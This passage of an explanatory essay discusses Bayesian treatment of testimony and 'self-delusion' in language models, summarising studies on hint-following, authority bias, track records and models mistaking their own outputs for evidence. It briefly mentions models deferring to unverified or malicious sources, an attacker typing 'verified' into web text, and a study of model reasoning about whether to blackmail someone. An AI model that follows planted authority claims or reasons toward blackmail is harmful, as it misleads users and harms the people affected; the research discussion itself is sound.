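With two possible answers, the formula becomes log(r/(1−r)), and chance is 50 percent. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a game in which a model must judge which of two urns a chip came from. A simulated reporter draws another chip and announces its colour truthfully 80 percent of the time, though the model doesn't know this figure. Even if the urns had no colours in common, the report could be worth at most log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. A model that declines to assess the reporter in effect sets r at one half, which gives the report no weight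 and, in this game, discards useful evidence.

The formula is also of little use without a good estimate of r. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares several ways for a program to store facts that sources disagree about. When every source had the same assumed reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 and keeping the latest claim scored 73.5. When the program received reliabilities that matched the sources' true quality, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest claim scored 74.3.

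### Sources of unknown reliability

*Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies for estimating a stranger's reliability. A listener can assume a moderate default, for instance that people are right about 66 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, on the grounds that nobody would bother to communicate if people were no better than chance. Or the listener can judge the stranger by what they say, and trust them less if it sounds unlikely.

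The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a model in which a listener can judge the source and its claim together. A source is either fully reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let t be the probability that the source is reliable, a the probability that a randomizer would assert the claim, and h the probability of the claim H before anyone asserts it. In the simplest version, where the source reports directly on H, a report in favour of H gives

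$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,[\,t + a(1-t)\,]}{ht + a(1-t)}, \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{ht}{ht + a(1-t)}.$$

Both have the same denominator, the total probability of hearing the report. Trust in the source rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller. Suppose t and a are both one half. The last column of the table shows what happens when the same speaker then makes an unrelated claim that the listener had considered 50 percent likely.

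| Probability of the claim beforehand | Probability after the report | Probability that the speaker is reliable (50% beforehand) | Probability of a second, 50-50 claim once the speaker makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% | 82% |

An unlikely claim becomes somewhat more believable when someone asserts it, because the speaker might be reliable. But asserting it makes the speaker less credible on balance, which also makes their later claims less believable. People reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed either to a clinical nurse specialist or to a drug addict. The speaker's apparent reliability affected how convincing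 participants found the claim, and the claim affected how reliable they found the speaker. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also report support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust changes.

The worst source this model allows is one that answers at random, so a report can never count as evidence against its own claim. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's alternative lets the listener consider a range of possible reliabilities, down to sources who are always wrong. On their model, a used-car dealer's praise for one car over another can be a reason to prefer the other car.

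A listener who judges speakers by their claims and starts with a bad estimate can follow Bayes' rule correctly and still grow more distrustful of people who are right. If an assistant is 90 percent sure the answer is 1932 and a user correctly says 1934, the assistant will consider the user less reliable and give less weight to their next correction. Collins and colleagues note that simulated groups following the Olsson and Angere model typically split into opposed camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence that the opposite is true.

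### Three repetitions and three witnesses

Suppose the assistant gives a claim a 10 percent probability, with t and a at one half as before. One report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability to 25 percent. If three people with separate sources of information report the same thing, the ratios multiply to 27, and the probability should rise to 75 percent.

A user who types the claim three times has given only one report. Someone who has made a claim once may well repeat it whether or not it is true, so the second and third statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 25 percent. Three web pages that copied their date from the same press release also count as one report, although they look like independent sources.

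Bovens and Hartmann consider a case in between, in which one instrument takes the same measurement afresh several times. If the instrument is a randomizer, each reading is a new coin toss, so agreement among the readings is evidence that it works. For n favourable readings the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{t + (1-t)a^n}{(1-t)a^n},$$

which equals 9 for three readings here. The claim then reaches 50 percent, halfway between the repeated remark and the three witnesses.

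In their analysis, independent sources are not always better. Two reports from separate instruments confirm a claim more than two from the same instrument only if 1 − 2(1−a)(1−t) is greater than zero. When t and a are both 0.1, this expression is negative, and two fresh readings from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 12, against 4.5 for one reading from each of two instruments. A randomizer would rarely produce the same result twice, so the second reading removes much of the doubt about the instrument. With a new instrument, the listener starts again with the same low trust.

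A user who repeats a date from memory does not make it more credible, and an assistant that runs a search twice gains support for the result only if the second search could have gone wrong in a different way. A faulty program can produce the same wrong answer every time instead of making random errors, so its consistency doesn't show whether the answer is right.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

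Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much such reports shift models' answers. They used three small models that reason before answering, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, and 800 four-choice questions for each. They added a hint to every question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", and replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog" in other runs. They picked X regardless of whether it was correct. They sampled each model's answer 200 or 500 times with and without the hint to estimate how much it changed the log-odds of X.

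In all three models the average shift was nearly the same whether the model had initially given X a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent. The other three answers kept roughly the same proportions to one another. Guo and colleagues summarize the result as

$$\hat\pi(X \mid \text{hint}) \;\propto\; \pi(X)\, e^{\alpha_s + \eta},$$

where π(X) is the probability without the hint, α depends on the source s, and η depends on the question and the suggested answer. The probabilities of the other answers change only because all four must add up to one. Bayes' rule prescribes this form too, because a source of fixed accuracy has the same likelihood ratio whatever the listener believed beforehand.

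The sizes of the shifts are harder to defend. The professor shifted Qwen by an average of 3.86 and Gemma by 3.42. The dog shifted them by 2.40 and 2.08, almost exactly as much as the friend did. By the formula for four options, a shift of 2.40 would be right for a source that is 79 percent accurate. The term η also varied a good deal from question to question, and on questions where the friend had a large influence, the dog usually did too. The models' susceptibility therefore mostly did not come from a judgment about what the particular source was likely to know.

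To test this more directly, the researchers told Qwen and Gemma which option a predictor had chosen and the probability that the predictor was correct. The prompt also said that when the predictor was wrong, it chose at random among the wrong options. The formula rests on these assumptions, so its values can serve as the standard. The table gives average shifts in log-odds on 200 questions for each model.

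| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. As the stated accuracy increases from 5 to 95 percent, the correct shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma gave too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones. Qwen's shift was about right at 95 percent, so it would have looked well calibrated in an experiment that tested only good sources.

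The models could move away from an answer when the hint explicitly rejected it. If the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from the predictor's low accuracy that its choice of X was a reason against X. They also moved towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", though only by about 0.44 on average. When the hint appeared in a retrieved web page, a warning not to rely on the page reduced the hint's effect by one to two units but left it well above zero.

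Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have caused this. Developers often train models by rewarding responses that people prefer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the reward favours agreeing with hints, the best policy under this penalty adds a constant R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every source whose hints earn the same reward, however little the source knows.

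That result compares the trained model with the original on the same hinted question, while the experiments compare hinted and unhinted questions within the trained model. The researchers connect the two with the identity Δ = A + B − C, where Δ is the difference the experiments measure. A is the original model's response to the hint, B is what training adds on the hinted question, and C is training's side effect on the unhinted question.

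They tried this on a very small model trained from scratch on 800 artificial questions. It first learned that one source's hints carried no information and another's were right about 47.5 percent of the time. They then rewarded it equally for following either. It came to follow both sources, but the informative one more strongly, much as the language models followed the professor more than the dog. The experiment shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did in Qwen or Gemma, whose training the researchers could not inspect. They also chose which stage of training to analyse because its curves resembled those of the language models.

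### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, stated higher confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post. But their stated confidence did not always reflect whether they used the evidence. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5 received explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Its accuracy rose from 67 percent without evidence to 85.4 percent with it, so it was using the answers in those explanations. Its average confidence barely changed, from 85.1 to 83.5 percent.

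Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked whether following a source is the same tendency as agreeing with a user. They gave eight models trivia questions together with a wrong answer. One version said "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", and in another the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of X. In seven of the eight models, the verified source changed 45 to 88 percent of the answers that had been correct without it. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed neither cue more than its baseline. In most of the others, the source had more influence than the user. On 512 matched questions, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the wrong answer 75.4 percent of the time when the source endorsed it and 25.4 percent when the user did.

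The researchers then looked for the difference inside the models. A model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for a plain question from those for a question with a cue gives a direction that roughly corresponds to the cue. When the researchers removed the source direction from Qwen3.5-27B, its agreement with wrong sources fell by 69.6 points and its agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with sources by 10.8 points and with users by 41.6. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar separation. The separation was less clean in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the source direction also lowered agreement with users by 37.2 points. The method gave no usable result in two other models.

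Training a model to resist pressure from its users may therefore make it no less likely to believe a web page whose own text says it is verified.

It is less clear how many of the changed answers were irrational. "Verified" suggests a more reliable source than a stranger who is "pretty sure", so a Bayesian would expect some difference in their effects. A model that is 80 percent sure of one answer should switch if a sufficiently reliable source names another, and flip rates alone do not show how sure the models were. A better objection is that Kumar and Chopra's notes gave no evidence that anyone had verified anything, and an attacker can type "verified" as easily as an honest source can.

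### Track records and the evidence behind them

A record of past performance is better evidence of reliability than a label. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models about a fictional village where two men forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. A twenty-week log showed that one man had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. On new river forecasts, the models assigned a prediction a probability 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points higher when it came from the better forecaster than when it came from the worse one.

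We can roughly estimate how large that gap should be by assuming that each man's accuracy was initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. After k successes in n attempts, the expected accuracy is then (k+1)/(n+2), which is 86 percent for one man and 50 percent for the other. If the two river levels are equally likely beforehand, forecasts based on the two men's claims should differ by 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts differed by 37.8 points, close to this estimate, while GPT-5's differed by 19.3, about half of it.

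Guan then had one of the men endorse either a natural or a spiritual explanation of some other event, such as attributing a summer fever to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better record added 18.2 to 30.3 points to natural explanations and at most 5.8 to spiritual ones. In the sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, the record had little effect outside river forecasts.

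Part of this gap comes from the low starting probabilities of the spiritual explanations, which the models put at 7 percent or less when nobody endorsed them. The same trust, expressed as a likelihood ratio of 3, raises a claim's probability from 40 to 67 percent but only from 5 to 14 percent. Guan therefore also cast the models as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting probabilities to between 26 and 63 percent. The gap disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B but remained in the other four models. In those four, the record itself seems to have counted for less on spiritual matters. That is defensible, since skill at forecasting a river is poor evidence of knowledge about ghosts, and local reductionists ask for evidence of the speaker's reliability on the specific subject.

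When the better forecaster credited his success to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, models also gave his claims about natural causes less weight, by roughly 5 to 18 points. This fits Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an implausible claim makes its source seem less reliable.

Guan's other results suggest that models sometimes judge credibility by how well the speaker matches the vocabulary. People in 24 countries had rated obscure New Age statements more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly favored the spiritual leader, but switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in the language of physics. Both versions were meaningless, so neither speaker could have had relevant expertise. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the finding may not be general.

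The size of a source's record also matters. A source that was right 18 times out of 20 and one that was right 900 times out of 1,000 both have a success rate of 90 percent, but a few new mistakes should lower trust in the first far more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a belief predicts from its weight, the number of new observations it takes to balance it. In the paper's coin example, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is estimated as (k+1)/(n+2), which gives 50 percent after either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head raises the first estimate to 60 percent but the second only to about 51 percent.

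Researchers gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full list of tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, and then showed them new tosses. A list of 64 tosses and a summary of the same 64 contain the same evidence, so they should be equally hard to overturn. Depending on the model, the list carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary as much as 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A rate that a source had merely reported could also be impossible to shift or carry the weight of 54 observations, depending on how the researchers asked about it.

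When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, both forms were worth 58 to 67, but the models then relied on those counts even when they were wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time from the text they reread. A model weighing testimony may therefore respond as much to the wording of a source's record as to its length.

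### A stated accuracy is also a claim

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the models' only evidence that the predictor was right 25 percent of the time was a statement in the prompt. A model might reasonably doubt that statement, as it might doubt anything else a user says. If so, Bayes' rule does not require a shift of zero, and the comparison in the table may be unfair.

The excuse can be put in numbers. Suppose the model believes the stated accuracy r with probability c, and otherwise falls back on a default accuracy d. The accuracy it should use is the average

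$$r' = c\,r + (1-c)\,d.$$

Qwen's shifts at stated accuracies of 0 and 100 percent correspond to r' values of about 71 and 96 percent. Solving for the two unknowns gives c = 0.25 and d = 0.95 for Qwen, and c = 0.08 and d = 0.71 for Gemma. These figures are rough because they treat an average over many questions as a single question. For the excuse to hold, Qwen would have to give the description of the predictor about a one in four chance of being true, while assuming that a predictor it knew nothing else about was right about 95 percent of the time.

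That combination is strange because the user supplies both the predictor's accuracy and its prediction in the same message. A model that thinks the user is probably wrong about the accuracy has little reason to accept their word about the prediction. A default of 95 percent is also much higher than the 66 percent that *Knowledge through social networks* gives as an example for strangers, on questions with only two answers.

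The excuse is better for some of the other hints. People seldom mention a useless opinion for no reason, so "my dog thinks the answer is (C)" may be a user's joking way of giving their own view. This would explain why the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect, though it would not justify treating the user as 79 percent accurate on exam questions. The small shift towards the malicious actor's answer is even easier to explain. If Qwen thought it a little under 60 percent likely that the source was malicious, and so always wrong, and otherwise trusted the hint as much as the dog's, the shift would be 0.44.

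A model cannot make a general policy of doubting its prompt either, because all information about a source's reliability reaches it as text. Guan's log of forecasts was no more verifiable than a stated percentage, but the models used it, and in some cases gave it about the right weight. These models were mostly much larger than the ones that followed the dog, and they saw individual successes and failures instead of a single figure. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters because sampling hundreds of answers to each question takes so much compute, and they leave open whether larger models respond to hints in the same way.

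## Why a model's own statement is usually not new evidence

In the bridge conversation, the assistant first answered "1932" only because the user had just said so. The calculation already includes the user's remark, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of 1934 should stay at 75 percent. If the assistant counted its answer as another source for 1932, it would be counting the user's remark twice.

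Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave the first full account of how a sequence model, a program that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, can mistake its own output for evidence. They call this self-delusion. They open with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food restaurant's AI what is on the menu. The AI says cheeseburgers, the customer corrects it to tacos, and the AI agrees. Asked again, it says cheeseburgers, accepts the same correction, and then says cheeseburgers a third time. They argue that the AI's first guess became part of the text it predicts from, and that the AI then treated this guess as evidence about the menu.

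The dialogue is exaggerated. By the last question, the transcript contains four statements for tacos and two for cheeseburgers, so even an AI that fully trusted its own statements should have chosen tacos. The next example isolates the mechanism better.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

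As a predictor, the model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When it sees the expert open box 1, it infers that the prize is there. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the expert opens, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Now suppose the model plays in the expert's place, with no information about where the prize is. It samples its choice from its prediction of the expert's choice, which gives each box a probability of one half. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. Half the time, that box will contain a frog, an outcome to which the model assigned probability zero.

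The error is in the 1 and the 0 in the formula. These are the probabilities that an expert would open box 1 if the prize were there and if it were not. The model chose without that knowledge, so it had the same probability q of opening box 1 in both cases:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \frac12.$$

The do-operator in the expression do(a=1) marks a value that someone set rather than observed. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, and therefore about the rain, but someone who turned it on themselves cannot. The pavement gets just as slippery either way. Updating on an observed value is called conditioning, and setting a value is called intervening.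 To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes the factor that linked the value to its usual causes and keeps everything else.

In the box game, the prize's location normally causes the expert's choice, and the two together determine what the expert finds. When the model chooses blindly, the location no longer influences the choice, but the two still determine what the model finds, so it can learn from opening the box. If it sees a frog, it knows the prize is in the other box. Ortega and colleagues give the general rule that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

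Another, longer game uses a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert whom the model imitates picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that treats its own choices as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that an arm is best by 6 whenever it picks that arm. A payout multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure by one third, so picking an arm and winning nothing still doubles them. One failed attempt raises the model's estimate that the arm is best from 20 percent to 33 percent, when it should fall to about 8 percent.

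In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the conditioning model settled on the best arm once and on a bad arm twice. In one run it chose a bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm produced a reward only five times. The model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of each run.

The same correction applies to text. Suppose that a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂, and the user writes x₃. Let θ now stand for whatever the user knows and the model doesn't. The model should calculate

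$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(x_1 \mid \theta)\, P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

Ordinary conditioning would add the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the probability that a person who knew θ would have written x₂. The model's words still appear in the last factor because the user is responding to them. "No, it's tacos" makes little sense without the claim it denies, and a user who reads "1932" and doesn't object provides slight evidence for that date. The model should use its earlier words to interpret the user's replies, but not as a report about the world.

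### Evidence screens off the statement

The result doesn't depend on boxes or experts. Let E be everything the model had to go on when it made a statement S, including what it learned in training. If S depended only on E and on the random draw that selects each token, then S was equally probable whether or not a claim H is true:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E, H)}{P(S \mid E, \neg H)} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(H \mid E, S) = P(H \mid E).$$

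In this case E screens off S from H. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. A detective who already knows that the suspect was there during the crime learns nothing more about guilt from the prints. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies the idea to experts. A geologist's bare assertion is evidence because it suggests that good arguments exist. A listener who has the arguments in full and can follow them learns very little more from the geologist's reputation.

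Self-delusion comes from using the wrong likelihood, not from Bayes' rule. A model could safely condition on its own statement if it used the probability that it would itself have made that statement given E. But a model that has learned only from experts has only the probability that an expert would have made it. The do-operator removes that likelihood from the update when the statement is the model's own.

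Double counting can quickly produce large errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the evidence makes a model 60 percent confident of A. The model answers A, then treats its own answer as the word of an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, which multiplies the odds of A by 9. It repeats the answer and updates on it in the same way. The last column shows the effect of the user then supplying an independent report that favours B with a likelihood ratio of 9.

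| | Odds of A | Probability of A | Probability of A after the report for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 14% |
| After reading its answer once | 13.5 to 1 | 93% | 60% |
| After reading it a second time | 121.5 to 1 | 99% | 93% |

If the model's initial confidence was well calibrated, A is wrong in 40 percent of such cases, however often the model repeats it. The model that used only the evidence drops A when it sees the report, but the other two keep A because a single repetition is enough to cancel the report.

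Weatherson asks how many pieces of evidence a rational person has after judging, on the basis of evidence E, that a claim is true. Counting both E and the judgment looks like double counting. To avoid this, one can say either that E screens off the judgment, meaning that the judgment adds no support once E is counted, or that the judgment screens off E. Weatherson argues that several prominent views in epistemology rely on the second principle, and that it is false.

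One of Weatherson's cases comes from David Christensen. Someone derives a conclusion by logic, then learns they have taken a drug that impairs most people's reasoning. Christensen thinks this counts against the conclusion. Weatherson replies that the premises still entail it, so the person has lost their grounds only if their judgment had replaced the premises as the basis for the conclusion. An assistant is in a similar position when a user says it often misreads dates. If its earlier answer had replaced the engineer's report as its evidence, it would have little left to rely on, but the report is still in the context, so the assistant can reread it.

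### When a model's own words do carry information

Conditioning on its own statements does no harm when a model knows everything relevant that the people it imitates knew. If the boxes were glass, the model could see where the prize was, and the two formulas would agree. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is also small when the observations nearly determine the hidden facts, as when a customer pastes in the whole menu.

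Some statements make themselves true. Ortega and colleagues consider a version of the game in which the choice of box comes first and determines where the prize is, so the choice does reveal the location. Similarly, an assistant that names the heroine of a story Anna can rely on that name later.

A statement can also record work that would take effort to repeat. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from reading that 37 times 86 is 3,182, because the answer follows from the question alone. But a model that cannot multiply the numbers in one step can still do it in several, writing down each result. If such working is right 95 percent of the time, the model should be about 95 percent confident in the written answer, even if it would have been unsure without the working. Redoing the multiplication by another method would add evidence, but copying the answer out again would not. Yudkowsky similarly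 concedes that experts keep some authority even after giving their arguments, because a listener may lack the experience to judge each step.

This exception covers only work that the model has done. The blog post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes a model that imitates a person who is better at mental arithmetic. The person seldom uses a calculator, so the model uses one less often than it should and writes down a number it has not properly worked out. That number may be a guess, even though it looks like the result of a calculation.

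Finally, the model may not have written the statement. A message that a developer inserted in the assistant's name may contain information that the model never had. It then counts as testimony, with a weight that depends on its real author. Suppose that with probability w the author was an independent source with 90 percent accuracy, and that otherwise the model wrote A itself, as it would 60 percent of the time on this evidence. The likelihood ratio is

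$$\frac{0.9\,w + 0.6\,(1-w)}{0.1\,w + 0.6\,(1-w)}.$$

If w is 0.1, this is about 1.15, which raises confidence from 60 percent to 63 percent. If w is 0.5, it is about 2.1, which raises confidence from 60 percent to 76 percent. So a slight doubt about who wrote the statement justifies only a small change in confidence. The screening-off argument also assumes that E is still available. If E is no longer in the context, the statement may be the only remaining record of it.

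### Why human transcripts teach the wrong lesson

Language models first learn from text that other people wrote. Another blog post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, explains why this encourages self-delusion. Its example is a document in which a Princeton physics professor calls a certain method the state of the art in an obscure field. A model with no earlier information about the method can safely predict that the professor will keep treating it as the best, and that it probably is. The writer of a training text may know things the model hasn't learned, so the model predicts the rest of the text better if it treats what the writer has said so far as evidence.

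When the model generates the text itself, the text no longer reflects what an informed author knew. If the model doesn't know which method is best and names one anyway, the name is a guess. But in training it learned to treat such statements as evidence of what the author knew, so it now treats its own guess as something a professor knew. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the same process, in which imitating a better-informed person is mathematically equivalent to guessing the facts that person would have known and then acting as confidently as if one had observed them.

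*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary use. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper randomly guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the paper, so the model may infer that its own guess was informed and defend it in whatever it writes next. Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Even a perfect predictor of human text would have it, because the inference is correct when a human wrote the text.

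*instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that training a model to be a chat assistant in effect teaches it that an ideal expert is writing its replies. Experts rarely interrupt themselves to say that they have just made a mistake, so the model predicts that it won't either. In terms of the table above, this training raises the reliability the model attributes to its own words, unless it also gives the model a clear signal that this is wrong. The post presents this as one of several causes of overconfidence. Another is that the people who write training examples can't teach the model to admit ignorance until they find out what it doesn't know.

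### Training on the model's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to teach the distinction. The model plays many games in which an expert knows θ and the model doesn't. At each turn, the model predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction, and takes it. The expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the training procedure penalizes the model for having given that action a low probability. Only the model's action is kept in the history. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the model learns from an action that nobody took. For observations, such as what is in the box, the model learns from what happened, which they call factual teaching.

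The method works because the model sampled its past actions without access to θ. Those actions help predict what the expert would do next only through their consequences, so a model trained to minimize its penalties learns not to treat them as evidence about θ. In the box game, the trained model would still assign a probability of one half to a frog after choosing a box. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model makes the best attainable predictions by treating its past actions as interventions.

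The drawback is that an expert must be present during training. Recorded games cannot replace the expert, because once the model makes a different move from the recorded expert, the record no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to another record that begins with the model's move doesn't help, because the expert in that game may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021. They add that in chat, either party might produce any given word, so a model would need to learn how to treat each word both when it wrote the word and when the other party did.

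Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need the expert if it sees the results of its own attempts. They built a padlock game with 15 switches, in which the correct settings for the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data always know the code, so a small model trained on their games learned to expect the padlock to open once a player had flipped the last switches, even when the player was the model itself and had only guessed. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labelling those in which it had not found the code as failures.

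Retraining corrected the model's expectations about its guesses without improving the guesses. Douglas and colleagues' measure of delusion, which compares the model's predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the padlock about as often as before, in 17.1 percent of games compared with 16.3, as expected when the code changes every time and can't be learned through practice. The network had only three layers, and they leave tests on full-scale language models for later work.

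Developers already train chat assistants on their own outputs, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that this favours good calibration, because an overconfident agent loses reward. The argument holds only when the reward depends on being right. If human raters prefer confident answers and cannot check them, the reward may strengthen the delusion instead.

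### Signs of self-delusion in language models

A model can treat its own words differently only if it can distinguish them from other text. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model wrote and the same word from outside as two different symbols. Asvin G. and Lindsey found something like this inside Llama-3.1-70B. The model represented its own uncertainty, and how surprising each new word was, in nearly unrelated directions depending on whether it was reading conversations with its own replies or another model's, even though the format was identical.

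They also examined OLMo-3 32B at successive stages of training. The original model, trained only to predict text, was no more confident when predicting its own writing than when predicting other models'. After training on example answers, it was more confident when predicting its own writing, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the difference to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened it. Neither the example-answer stage nor the preference stage trained the model on its own outputs, so a model can apparently learn to recognise its writing without the kind of practice Douglas and colleagues describe.

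A model's ability to recognize its own words doesn't show that it draws the right conclusion from them. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured models' certainty about the next word, not about facts. A model that mistook its own words for an expert's would also become more certain about the next word. Researchers who asked models about facts have found that a model can be more confident in an answer merely because it can see that it gave that answer.

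In other experiments, language models have behaved much like Ortega's slot-machine player. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models playing such games often repeat whichever action is most frequent in their context, even when it earns little reward. The paper attributes this to training on existing text and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this repetition, but it still explored too little, sticking with the best action it had already tried. Self-delusion would produce the repetition, but so would a simpler tendency to copy frequent words.

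*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a closer match to the Maxwell example. It quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a question about a researcher's honours. The model first suggested that an AI society had recognised him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it could check his CV and that it knew of a list on the society's website, and it grew more confident in an answer that was wrong. The model had invented these supporting details, though they read like a record of research. When the model reasoned for longer, its wrong final answers also tended to appear earlier in its reasoning.

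Experiments that plant a sentence in a model's reasoning may underestimate how much the model's own sentences affect it, because a planted sentence may be a poor substitute for one the model wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or contexts, had almost no effect, while sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point had larger effects. This may be because the plausible sentences fit the surrounding argument better, so the result doesn't show that the model treats its own sentences as evidence.

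A broader test uses a property of rational belief. If a reasoner at 70 percent could predict that more thought would take it to 80, it should already be at 80. The expected change in belief is therefore zero whatever the starting point:

$$E[\,b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}} \mid b_{\text{now}}\,] = 0.$$

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models for it by having GPT-4o estimate, at each step of a model's reasoning, how strongly the model believed a claim. The score measures how well the current belief predicts the next change, and a positive score means that the model moves further towards the view it already favours. The questions covered forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, scores were positive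 in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a claim that starts 50 percentage points higher than another gains about 5 points more at each step. On forecasts, models with scores near zero did slightly better than a constant answer of 50 percent, while models with scores around 0.04 did worse.

This pattern would arise if a model kept stating its most likely answer and counting each statement as support. However, the score alone cannot identify self-delusion. In the box game, the deluded model goes from 50 percent to either 0 or 100 with equal probability, so its average change is zero and it would pass the test. A positive score could also have other causes, such as a model looking only for arguments for the answer it already favours.

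DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored lower than DeepSeek V3 in all three subjects when the models received no special instructions. R1 scored 0.021 to V3's 0.034 for forecasts, 0.050 to 0.116 for opinions, and 0.068 to 0.103 for papers. This is consistent with the proposed remedy, in which practice on its own outputs makes a model less inclined to believe itself. But the two models differ in other ways, and He and colleagues did not study the effect of such training systematically.

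## Earlier statements whose reasons are no longer available

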